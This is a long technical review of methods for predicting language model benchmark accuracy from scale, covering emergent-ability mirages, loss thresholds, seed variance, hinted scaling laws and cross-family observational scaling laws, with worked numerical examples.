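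"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple choice grade. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The jumps disappeared under this score, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities.

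They also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new score, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs it rose sharply at a certain network size. In a second experiment, they trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of short sequences with every character classified correctly jumped.

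These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one did so in a language model on a different task. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that it doesn't deny that language models can have emergent abilities. It also mentions two ways some jumps could be real. The power law for loss may have breaks, or a task may need several skills, so that a model succeeds only once it has learned them all.

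### Errors in a chain of reasoning

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, built a benchmark of 100 questions with step-by-step solutions. Half the questions ask for a date and take five steps. For example, someone says on a Korean holiday that "the day before yesterday" was their birthday, and the model has to give the lunar date three days after that birthday. The other half ask for a person's zodiac sign, given clues about age, schooling and forms of address, and take up to seven steps. GPT-4o marked the answers and identified the step at which each wrong answer failed.

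Among 19 models, scores were near zero below about 2×10²⁵ FLOP and then rose sharply. Son and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the accuracy of all but the five best models at each step, and used it to predict the accuracy of those five. The predictions were good at every intermediate step and failed only at the last, even though the last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division. They suggest that errors accumulate over the steps, and expect that splitting the tasks further would reveal purely linear trends.

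The study tried to predict the accuracy of the better models from that of the weaker ones, but its design makes the failure at the last step hard to interpret. Because the hidden models were chosen for their high scores, most of the remaining results were near zero, and a line fitted to them will tend to predict too low. If errors were accumulating, the curve should also bend a little more at each step, but the line failed only at the last one. The models came from different developers and differed in much besides compute. With only 50 questions in each half, a model with a true accuracy of 2% would score zero on a half more than a third of the time. The results are consistent with accumulated errors but don't establish them. They do show that a straight line can predict accuracy on parts of a task and fail to predict it on the whole task.

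### A threshold that survived a change of score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues reported a jump in accuracy that didn't go away. They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the team tested saved copies about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted accuracy on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

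On eight of the benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily from the start. Its correlation with loss was between −0.96 and −0.99, so a straight line fits these results well over the range tested. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), accuracy stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Du and colleagues describe this pattern with a two-part formula in which performance, measured relative to chance, is zero when loss is above the threshold and rises as loss falls below it.

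They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The first stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only up to the level that a model with no knowledge can reach. On four-option questions, a model that gives every option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence in an option picked at random averages 1.5. It can therefore halve its score by spreading its confidence evenly, without learning anything about the questions. The same effect could explain some of LaMDA's smooth improvement.

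Switching to a continuous score doesn't remove the jump for MMLU and C-Eval. Du and colleagues scored the mathematics problems only by exact match, so the many steps in a solution could explain that jump. The change at a loss of 2.2 may be a true threshold or only the flat lower part of an S-curve. A logistic curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100% is only 1.3 percentage points above the floor when it is four log-odds units below its midpoint, which is easy to mistake for no progress. The number 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

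### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer and several new co-authors later examined why multiple-choice accuracy is so hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke the calculation of accuracy into steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
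2. Turn the logarithm into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if that share is larger than any other option's.

They did this for five families of open models on 12 benchmarks. For every question, they measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability from step 1 had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After step 3, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and step 4 reduced that share further. The Brier score, a continuous score, removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but using it here instead of accuracy didn't restore the correlation lost in step 3. It can therefore remove jumps without making performance predictable from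 compute.

Most of the loss of predictability comes from the wrong options. If a model gives the correct option on a four-option question 40% of the probability, it gets the question right when the other three have 20% each, but wrong when one of them has 60%. A probability above 50% on the correct option always means a right answer and one below 25% always means a wrong one, but in between the outcome depends on how the model divides the rest. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities on the correct and wrong options usually both rise with compute, but that the probability on wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude.

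Loss on the correct answer can improve while accuracy stays at chance. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 1% and puts the other 96% on irrelevant words. A larger model has learned to answer with one of the four letters, but not which one is correct, so it gives each of them 25%. The log-probability of the correct answer has risen by 3.2, a large improvement, but its share of the probability on the four letters is still a quarter.

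For an individual question, therefore, no fixed curve, linear or logistic, can convert the probability of the correct answer into accuracy. A curve for the benchmark average might still work if probability is divided among the wrong options in a similar way from one model to the next. But averaging doesn't guarantee that it will, because a shift of probability between two wrong options can make a right answer wrong without making a wrong answer to another question right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do that accurately.

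### Hundreds of runs at the same size

Most scaling plots show one trained model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 small models at each size on their counting task and 200 at each size on an addition task, each from a different random seed. They tested whether the addition models, trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, could add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had failed, with few in between.

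As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, when the group of successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues also scored each sequence by the loss on its worst token, which has no cutoff. The results still had two peaks, so exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain the two groups of runs.

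They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Since training many large models from scratch is too expensive, they replaced the final layers of existing models with random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies still scored near 0% while others reached 25% or more, and at higher proportions all of them scored around chance or better. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better with 10% MMLU data. The distribution of loss on the MMLU answers across copies also had more than one peak, but the distribution of ordinary training loss had only one.

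The jump in Qwen2.5's accuracy comes mostly from learning to pick a letter, so it shows little about knowledge of the subjects. The same learning could explain part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, but it can't explain all of it, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format.

Averages over seeds can hide the two groups. Suppose failed runs score 2%, successful ones score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average then rises in a straight line from 11% to 81%, even though every model scores either 2% or 90%. A linear model would fit the averages perfectly but wouldn't describe the individual models. If the share of successes followed a logistic curve instead, the curve would give the chance that a training run succeeds at a given size, not the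 accuracy of the resulting model. This is how Berkson used the curve in his work on poisons, as a model of probability.

Average accuracy across training runs can fall even while the successful models improve. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes in which wider models had lower average accuracy, but only because fewer runs succeeded. Predicting the accuracy of the next model in a series may therefore require two curves, one for the chance that training succeeds and another for accuracy when it does. A developer with one model at each size has almost no data for estimating the chance of success.

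## Predicting accuracy within one training series

Many different curves can pass through the same few results, so a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. A better test is to fit a curve to small models, use it to predict the accuracy of a larger one, and then train the larger model to check the prediction. This test is cleanest within a training series, where a developer trains models of increasing size with the same recipe, so that they differ in little besides size and amount of training data.

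### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. The first predicts loss, L, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second step turns loss into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

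Here b is the floor, b + a is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. The formula is the same logistic link as before, with loss in place of ability. The floor and ceiling are fitted to the data along with the other parameters.

Meta used a method of this kind in 2024 to predict how Llama 3 would do on ARC Challenge. Later that year, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues applied it to eight multiple-choice benchmarks (*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, 2024). They measured loss only on the text of the correct answers. They used 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the accuracy of two larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models together used less than 1% of the compute that went into the two larger ones. This was a long extrapolation, because the 13-billion-parameter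 model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model.

The predictions were within two points on four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the other. The predictions were worst on ARC Challenge, at about 17% below the true accuracies.

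Bhagia and colleagues also tested the steps separately. When they gave the second step the large models' true losses, its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 3.7% and 3.5% of the true values. The first step's loss predictions were off by 5.2% and 6.6%. The S-curve therefore predicted accuracy fairly well from the true losses, and much of the error came from predicting the loss.

Predictions are least reliable where accuracy is rising fastest, because a given error in loss changes the predicted accuracy most there. This is also where developers most want predictions. On a four-option benchmark with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8, overestimating the loss by 0.04 lowers the predicted accuracy by six points at the midpoint of the curve, but by only about one point when accuracy has reached 96%.

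Two choices made the second step easier. Small models can't reliably answer with a letter, so the team had them compare the full text of each option. The team also added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. Few small models score near the ceiling, so this point probably strongly affects the fitted ceiling, and adding it means assuming that the benchmark has no faulty items.

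A developer can get some warning of a bad prediction before training the large model. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's loss fluctuated over its last ten saved copies. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting accuracy, apparently the error from the second step alone.

Poor tuning can also make the first step inaccurate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. The results showed no visible pattern with 4 combinations, a clear but imprecise curve with 64, and an accurate curve only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models than for large ones, so trying only a few combinations is more likely to miss them for small models, which distorts the curve.

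### Different training data, different curves

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes fell on one curve of accuracy against loss, but they trained all the models on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a broader result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures and tokenizers differ.

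The relationship between loss and accuracy can change when the data changes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both groups fell on the same curve for HellaSwag. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher than those trained on RedPajama, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching the measure of loss reversed which training data looked better. An analyst who reuses a loss-to-accuracy curve therefore has to keep the same training text and the same text for measuring loss.

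*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) deals with the problem by repeating both steps for every dataset. It compares 11 datasets, with 53 models for each, and measures loss on the benchmark answers, because a model trained on easy text gets a low training loss whatever the quality of that text. According to the fitted curves, models trained on web pages chosen for their resemblance to benchmark questions needed about a fifth of the compute to match the average accuracy of models trained on unfiltered text. On one collection of web text, the reduction in compute ranged from a factor of 1.8 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy. A curve of accuracy against compute is therefore also specific to the training data.

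The best recipe may also change with size. In the same experiments, keeping only the 3% of text that most resembled the benchmarks worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, but according to the fitted curves, keeping 30% would be better at 10²³ FLOP. Using one recipe throughout a series isolates the effect of size, but the developer may want a different recipe for the final model.

Another difficulty was that MMLU accuracy had an irregular relationship with loss in the standard format, where the model picks a letter. The relationship became smooth when the model compared the text of the options, as in the study by Bhagia and colleagues. But above about 10²¹ FLOP, models usually scored lower in this format than in the standard one. Developers publish the standard-format score, which the smoother curve doesn't predict.

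### How many tasks have a smooth curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted how often a simple curve works at all. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study of training series and checked whether accuracy formed a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss. It did on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where accuracy falls as loss improves
- non-monotonic, where it changes direction
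- noisy, where it improves but the points scatter widely
- trendless
- breakthrough, where it follows something like an S-curve

The 39% is a success rate for one kind of linear model. The two-step method should do better because its logistic curve can fit the breakthrough group. However, the method can't fit a task on which accuracy rises and then falls, or predict accuracy on a task with no trend.

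Some of the failures may come from the experiment rather than the task. CommonsenseQA was non-monotonic in one team's results and smooth in another's, but the two teams used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range, but showed one in the study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because one team's software contained wrong answers for it. They recommend checking for a smooth trend on each task and in each setting before extrapolating.

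### Log accuracy as a power law

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and predict accuracy directly from training compute, C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score. The formula is almost the same as the one Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used for answers of several tokens, with compute in place of the number of parameters. In the made-up example below, −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in compute, so each such increase replaces Q with its square root.

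| Compute | Q | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | | −4.60 | |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | −2.20 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 32% | 22 | −0.77 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 56% | 25 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 75% | 19 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 87% | 12 | 1.87 | 0.77 |

The curve is steepest at 37% accuracy. If this law is right, a straight line in log-odds fitted to low scores will overestimate progress, as it did for tasks in which every step must succeed. The gains in log-odds become roughly constant near the top of the curve, so a logistic curve is a good approximation there.

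The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. In the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the law to models trained with at most 6×10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible curve with a break in it had an average error of 2.5 points, although it did better than the simple law on six of the 12 benchmarks.

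Krajewski and colleagues then ran the two-step method on the same models.

| Method | Average error on held-out models (points) | Average error relative to true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct curve with one break | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, logistic curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The paper attributes the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second. The logistic second step predicted no better than a straight line here, even though it fitted the smaller models more closely. The curve with one break fitted them most closely but predicted less accurately than the simple power law.

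The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the two direct methods' averages match its separate results for just five: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and HellaSwag. The comparison therefore probably leaves out mathematics and code. The extrapolation was also much shorter than Bhagia and colleagues' was. Their average error was more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, so predicting accuracy without first predicting loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The choice of formula and the length of the extrapolation may matter more than the number of steps.

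The direct law assumes that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, although Krajewski and colleagues add a lower ceiling in an appendix for benchmarks with faulty items. They do not explain why the law holds, but suggest that the mix of item difficulties may be the reason. They also fitted it only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because results closer to chance were too noisy. If every small model scored near chance on a benchmark, there would be no usable results to fit.

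### Estimating ability from individual questions

Researchers can get more information from weak models by looking at their answers to each question. Truong and colleagues assume that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, then average the item curves to get a benchmark score. Their preferred version replaces right and wrong answers with the probability a model gives to the correct option, which can rise while the model's answer is still wrong.

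The test used models trained on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The task was to use results from smaller models to predict which of two datasets would give higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. Models trained on five of the datasets provided the estimates of the item parameters. For the other 20 datasets, each model's ability was estimated from only 50 questions per benchmark, although the ten benchmarks contain 37,682 questions in total.

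| Benchmarks | Result with item response models |
|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, MMLU | As good as the two-step method applied to probabilities |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, Social IQa | Better than the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful trend |

Truong and colleagues think the method failed on the last three because their questions are too alike. The standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge. If all the questions are about equally hard, choosing them carefully has little benefit.

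This test measures only whether the method ranks datasets correctly, which it could do while predicting every accuracy ten points too high. A second test is closer to the problem of predicting from the floor. The team split each benchmark into an easy half and a hard half, estimated ability from the easy half alone, and predicted the curve for the hard half. The predicted and actual curves were close, and abilities estimated on ARC Easy also predicted ARC Challenge well.

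But the difficulties of the hard questions had already been estimated from other models' responses, which isn't possible for a new benchmark until some models have begun to make progress on it. The item curves also have no guessing floor, although all ten benchmarks are multiple-choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' results on wrong options still apply, because a higher probability on the correct option doesn't always produce a correct answer.

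### Giving small models part of the solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the questions easier instead. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows it the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing combines the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger model, the teacher, which can see the solution.

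A hint level, H, sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They fit one curve to all the results at once:

accuracy = the larger of F and ℓ + (u − ℓ)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

In this formula, C is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, u is the ceiling, and ℓ is the lower end of the S-curve. F is a floor that keeps accuracy flat until the S-curve rises above it. The key assumption is that help (H) and scale (C) add up inside the logistic curve, so a given increase in H always has the same effect as a fixed increase in C.

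A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose F and ℓ are 0, u is 100%, every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds, and the full solution adds 8.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | Half the solution | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10²¹ | 1.8% | 50% | 98% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 98% | Almost 100% |

On a short test, the first two numbers in the "no hint" column would be hard to tell from zero. But the hinted scores in the top two rows are easy to measure, and we can use them to estimate the effects of both compute and hints. Those estimates are enough to predict a score of 50% for the largest model without a hint, by extrapolating to both more compute and less help.

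The main test used Delphi, an open training series with 12 levels of compute from 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, its models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9×10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. The team applied logit mixing to only the models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, and predicted the largest model's accuracy to within three points of the actual 25.9%. A logistic curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP still left it 12 points too low.

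Truncation and masking need no teacher, so the team also tried them on families of finished models, using competition mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They averaged the two methods' forecasts because, on Delphi, one tended to predict too low and the other too high. Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary logistic curve. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted almost 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

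These comparisons favor hints in two ways. The main results leave out cases where every model scored zero and cases where every model scored above zero, and an ordinary curve should do better in the second group. The hinted curve also has an adjustable ceiling, while the ordinary one always rises to 100%, so some of the improvement may come from the formula rather than the hints. The ceiling can't explain all of the improvement, because two scores near zero provide almost no information about any curve.

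The Delphi result also depended on averaging three runs, each with a different random seed, at every level of compute except the highest. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with this averaging and 10.2 points with only the original run at each level. Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed that runs of the same size can differ widely, and hints evidently don't remove that variation.

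The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which will be harder to get as benchmarks become more difficult. Logit mixing needs a good teacher that uses the same tokens as the model it helps. Forecasts were poor when the teacher came from the same family as that model. Delphi was the only true training series among the five families, so van Adrichem and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the error in the other four came from their method rather than from differences in how the models had been trained.

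Hints can also separate models with near-zero accuracy. In one test, seven models scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on the competition problems, and one hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five unhinted attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the right ranking was unclear, because ranking another group of seven weak models by average accuracy gave a very different order from ranking them by the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A single ability score may not be enough to describe how models differ when their accuracy is this low.

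## Regressions across published models

Few outside researchers can afford to train their own series of models, so most use published scores. The models behind those scores differ in training data and design as well as in size. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, used such scores to test the idea that a task that improves quickly from one model to the next will also improve quickly at the following step, but the data didn't support it.

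### One gain against the next

The main data came from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and its smaller versions. For each task, the author took the gain in accuracy from a small version to the 7-billion-parameter one and used linear regression to predict the gain from there to the full model. The correlation was about zero across BIG-bench tasks and across MMLU subjects. Gains between Gopher versions also did not predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variance in the gain from 62 to 540 billion, a correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude. Results were much the same on another 30 language tasks. The author concluded that recent improvement on a task has "exactly zero predictive power" for the next improvement.

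Readers of the post raised several objections:

- The gains were in percentage points, which shrink near 0% and 100%.
- Single tasks are noisy. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such scores a standard error of 7.
- Each regression used only three models. The full Gopher has 40 times as many parameters as the 7-billion version, so a task could go from floor to ceiling inside that gap.

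The correlation stayed at zero when the author reran the Gopher data in log-odds, and also when the author allowed for guessing on MMLU by subtracting 14 points, the lowest score of any model on any subject. Few scores were above 90%, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the lack of correlation.

The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative, because a model that gets lucky on a task seems to have improved a lot, and the next model then seems to improve little. A simulation with 60 tasks gave negative correlations when the noise was large compared with the real differences in how fast tasks improve. In the actual data, the correlation was negative only for the smallest Gopher models, up to 7 billion parameters. Noise and real differences could in principle cancel out, but the author thought this was unlikely to happen every time.

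### An example in which every score is predictable

Suppose five tasks follow the same logistic law, with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties from 0 to 4. Three models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4.

| Difficulty | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First gain (points) | Second gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 38 | 10 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 46 | 22 |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 38 | 38 |
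| 3 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 22 | 46 |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 10 | 38 |

The correlation between the two columns of gains is −0.61, although nothing in the table is random. Scores on easy tasks rise mostly early and then have little room left to rise, while scores on hard tasks rise mostly later. Every score can be calculated exactly from the law. For example, a task on which Model 2 gets 50% has log-odds of 0, and Model 3 adds 2, so it gets 88%. The scores of Models 2 and 3 have a correlation of +0.94, but someone who saw only the gains might think that progress on a task tends to reverse.

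Every gain in the table is exactly 2 in log-odds. Because the gains don't vary, their correlation is undefined. The average gain predicts each of them exactly, but correlation doesn't depend on the average.

Suppose the tasks are four-option multiple choice, so that every score has a floor of 25%. The correlation in points is still −0.61, but in ordinary log-odds, without correcting for the floor, it becomes +0.96, because the floor shrinks the gains on hard tasks at both steps. The choice of scale alone can therefore reverse the sign of the correlation. The author's 14-point correction on MMLU removed only part of the 25-point floor.

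### What noise does to the correlation

Real scores contain errors, so gains in log-odds differ between tasks even if all the tasks improve equally. The middle model's error, e₂, raises the first gain and lowers the second:

first gain = true gain + e₂ − e₁

second gain = true gain + e₃ − e₂

Suppose that each task has the same true gain at both steps, but some tasks improve faster than others. If V is the variance of the true gains across tasks and W is the variance of the error in one score, then

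correlation = (V − W) / (V + 2W)

| V as a multiple of W | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 |

The author was right that pure noise gives a negative correlation. But as one reader pointed out in reply to the post, by the same reasoning a correlation of zero can mean that some tasks improve consistently faster than others, by about as much as the noise.

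The balance doesn't have to be exact, either. With about 60 tasks, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.13, so a measured zero is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to +0.25. V could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 2 times W. Several results near zero are therefore less of a coincidence than they seem, particularly since several of the comparisons used the same Gopher models. The correlations were negative for the smallest models, whose real gains were small, and one reader thought PaLM's were positive, especially in log-odds. This is roughly what one would expect if real differences between tasks grow relative to the noise as models improve.

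Noise can also leave the correlation close to zero without any balance. Suppose the first two models are guessing on four-option tasks with 100 questions each, so any gain from the first to the second is pure luck. The third model averages 60%, and its true gains have a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks. The correlation between the gains in points is only −0.19, because real differences between tasks make up most of the variance in the second gain. Something similar may have happened on MMLU, where readers noted that the smaller models scored about as well as chance. The author replied that the 7-billion-parameter Gopher did significantly better than the 400-million-parameter version. But that compares average scores, and an equal improvement on every task would raise the average without affecting the correlation.

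A less reassuring possibility is that progress on each task really does speed up and slow down at random. This variation increases the denominator but not the numerator, so it too pulls the correlation towards zero. The regression can't separate this explanation from the others.

The post is therefore good evidence against forecasting from three widely spaced models by assuming that a task's last gain will continue. It doesn't show that scores are unpredictable, and it provides little evidence on whether a logistic link is right, because data that follow the link exactly can give almost any correlation. A better test is to fit the scores themselves, with more models.

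### Fitting scores instead of gains

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models, including versions of Gopher and PaLM, to train and test a small neural network. The network predicted a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On results held out at random, its predictions explained more than 95% of the variance, with a typical error of less than 5 points. When they held out every result for certain combinations of model family and task, the variance explained fell to 86%.

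The contrast with the zero correlations is smaller than it looks, partly because tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so a predictor can explain much of the variance in scores by learning which tasks are easy. In the random split, the training data may also have included the same model's scores on the same task with one and three worked examples, leaving the predictor to fill in only the score with two. One of the most predictable tasks was modified arithmetic, a breakthrough task. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data already included the jump in other model families or with other numbers of examples. Scores were harder to predict for larger models, which are the ones forecasters care about.

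David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) is closer to real forecasting. Owen used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of training compute. As within a training series, Owen estimated loss from model size and data, then accuracy from loss, but expressed the loss as "scaled compute", the amount of compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of model size and data.

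Owen then back-tested the method by hiding the models with the most scaled compute and predicting their scores. On MMLU and BIG-bench Hard (a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks), the average error was 6 points when predicting across one order of magnitude of compute. The error grew with larger extrapolations, and predictions were poor when all the models used for the fit scored near the floor. Owen extrapolated the curve and expected BIG-bench scores to pass the human level of 80% at about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, with roughly a 90% chance of passing it by 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as much compute.

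Errors varied much more on single tasks. They were below 10% for more than half of the tasks but far larger for some, particularly multiple-choice ones. Averages are easier to predict because the noise partly cancels and the steep parts of different tasks' curves fall at different amounts of compute. Even on single tasks, the predictions were more accurate than those of a simple baseline. Epoch AI attributes the failure of earlier analyses to find a pattern to the small number of models they included.

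An error of 6 points over a tenfold increase is large compared with the roughly 4 points that Bhagia and colleagues reported over a 200-fold increase within one training series. The benchmarks were different, so the comparison is loose. But Owen's first step does assume that one scaling law fits every developer's models, so the method cannot predict when a developer's unusually good training data will make its models score above the curve.

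### Abilities shared across model families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this problem by putting a few shared abilities between compute and accuracy:

S = θ·log C + ν

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here C is training compute, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the abilities. The numbers θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The second equation is the same for every family.

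They estimated the abilities from the scores of 77 base models in 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture the most variation, reduced the scores to three numbers that explained about 97% of the variance. The first alone explained nearly 80% and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Within a family, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

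The method therefore uses both models, treating accuracy on the standard benchmarks as linear in ability and accuracy on the benchmark it predicts as logistic. Strictly, the two assumptions conflict, because the standard benchmarks have floors and ceilings too. But some of them saturate early and others start to rise only later, so their weighted average keeps changing over a wide range. Ruan and colleagues report that their first ability measure varies smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

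For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: word unscrambling, questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models were already close to perfect, so they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of the compute to make the test harder. The predictions followed a smooth S-curve and were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. The fitted curves they published in May 2024 also extrapolated well to 20 models they collected by that September, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

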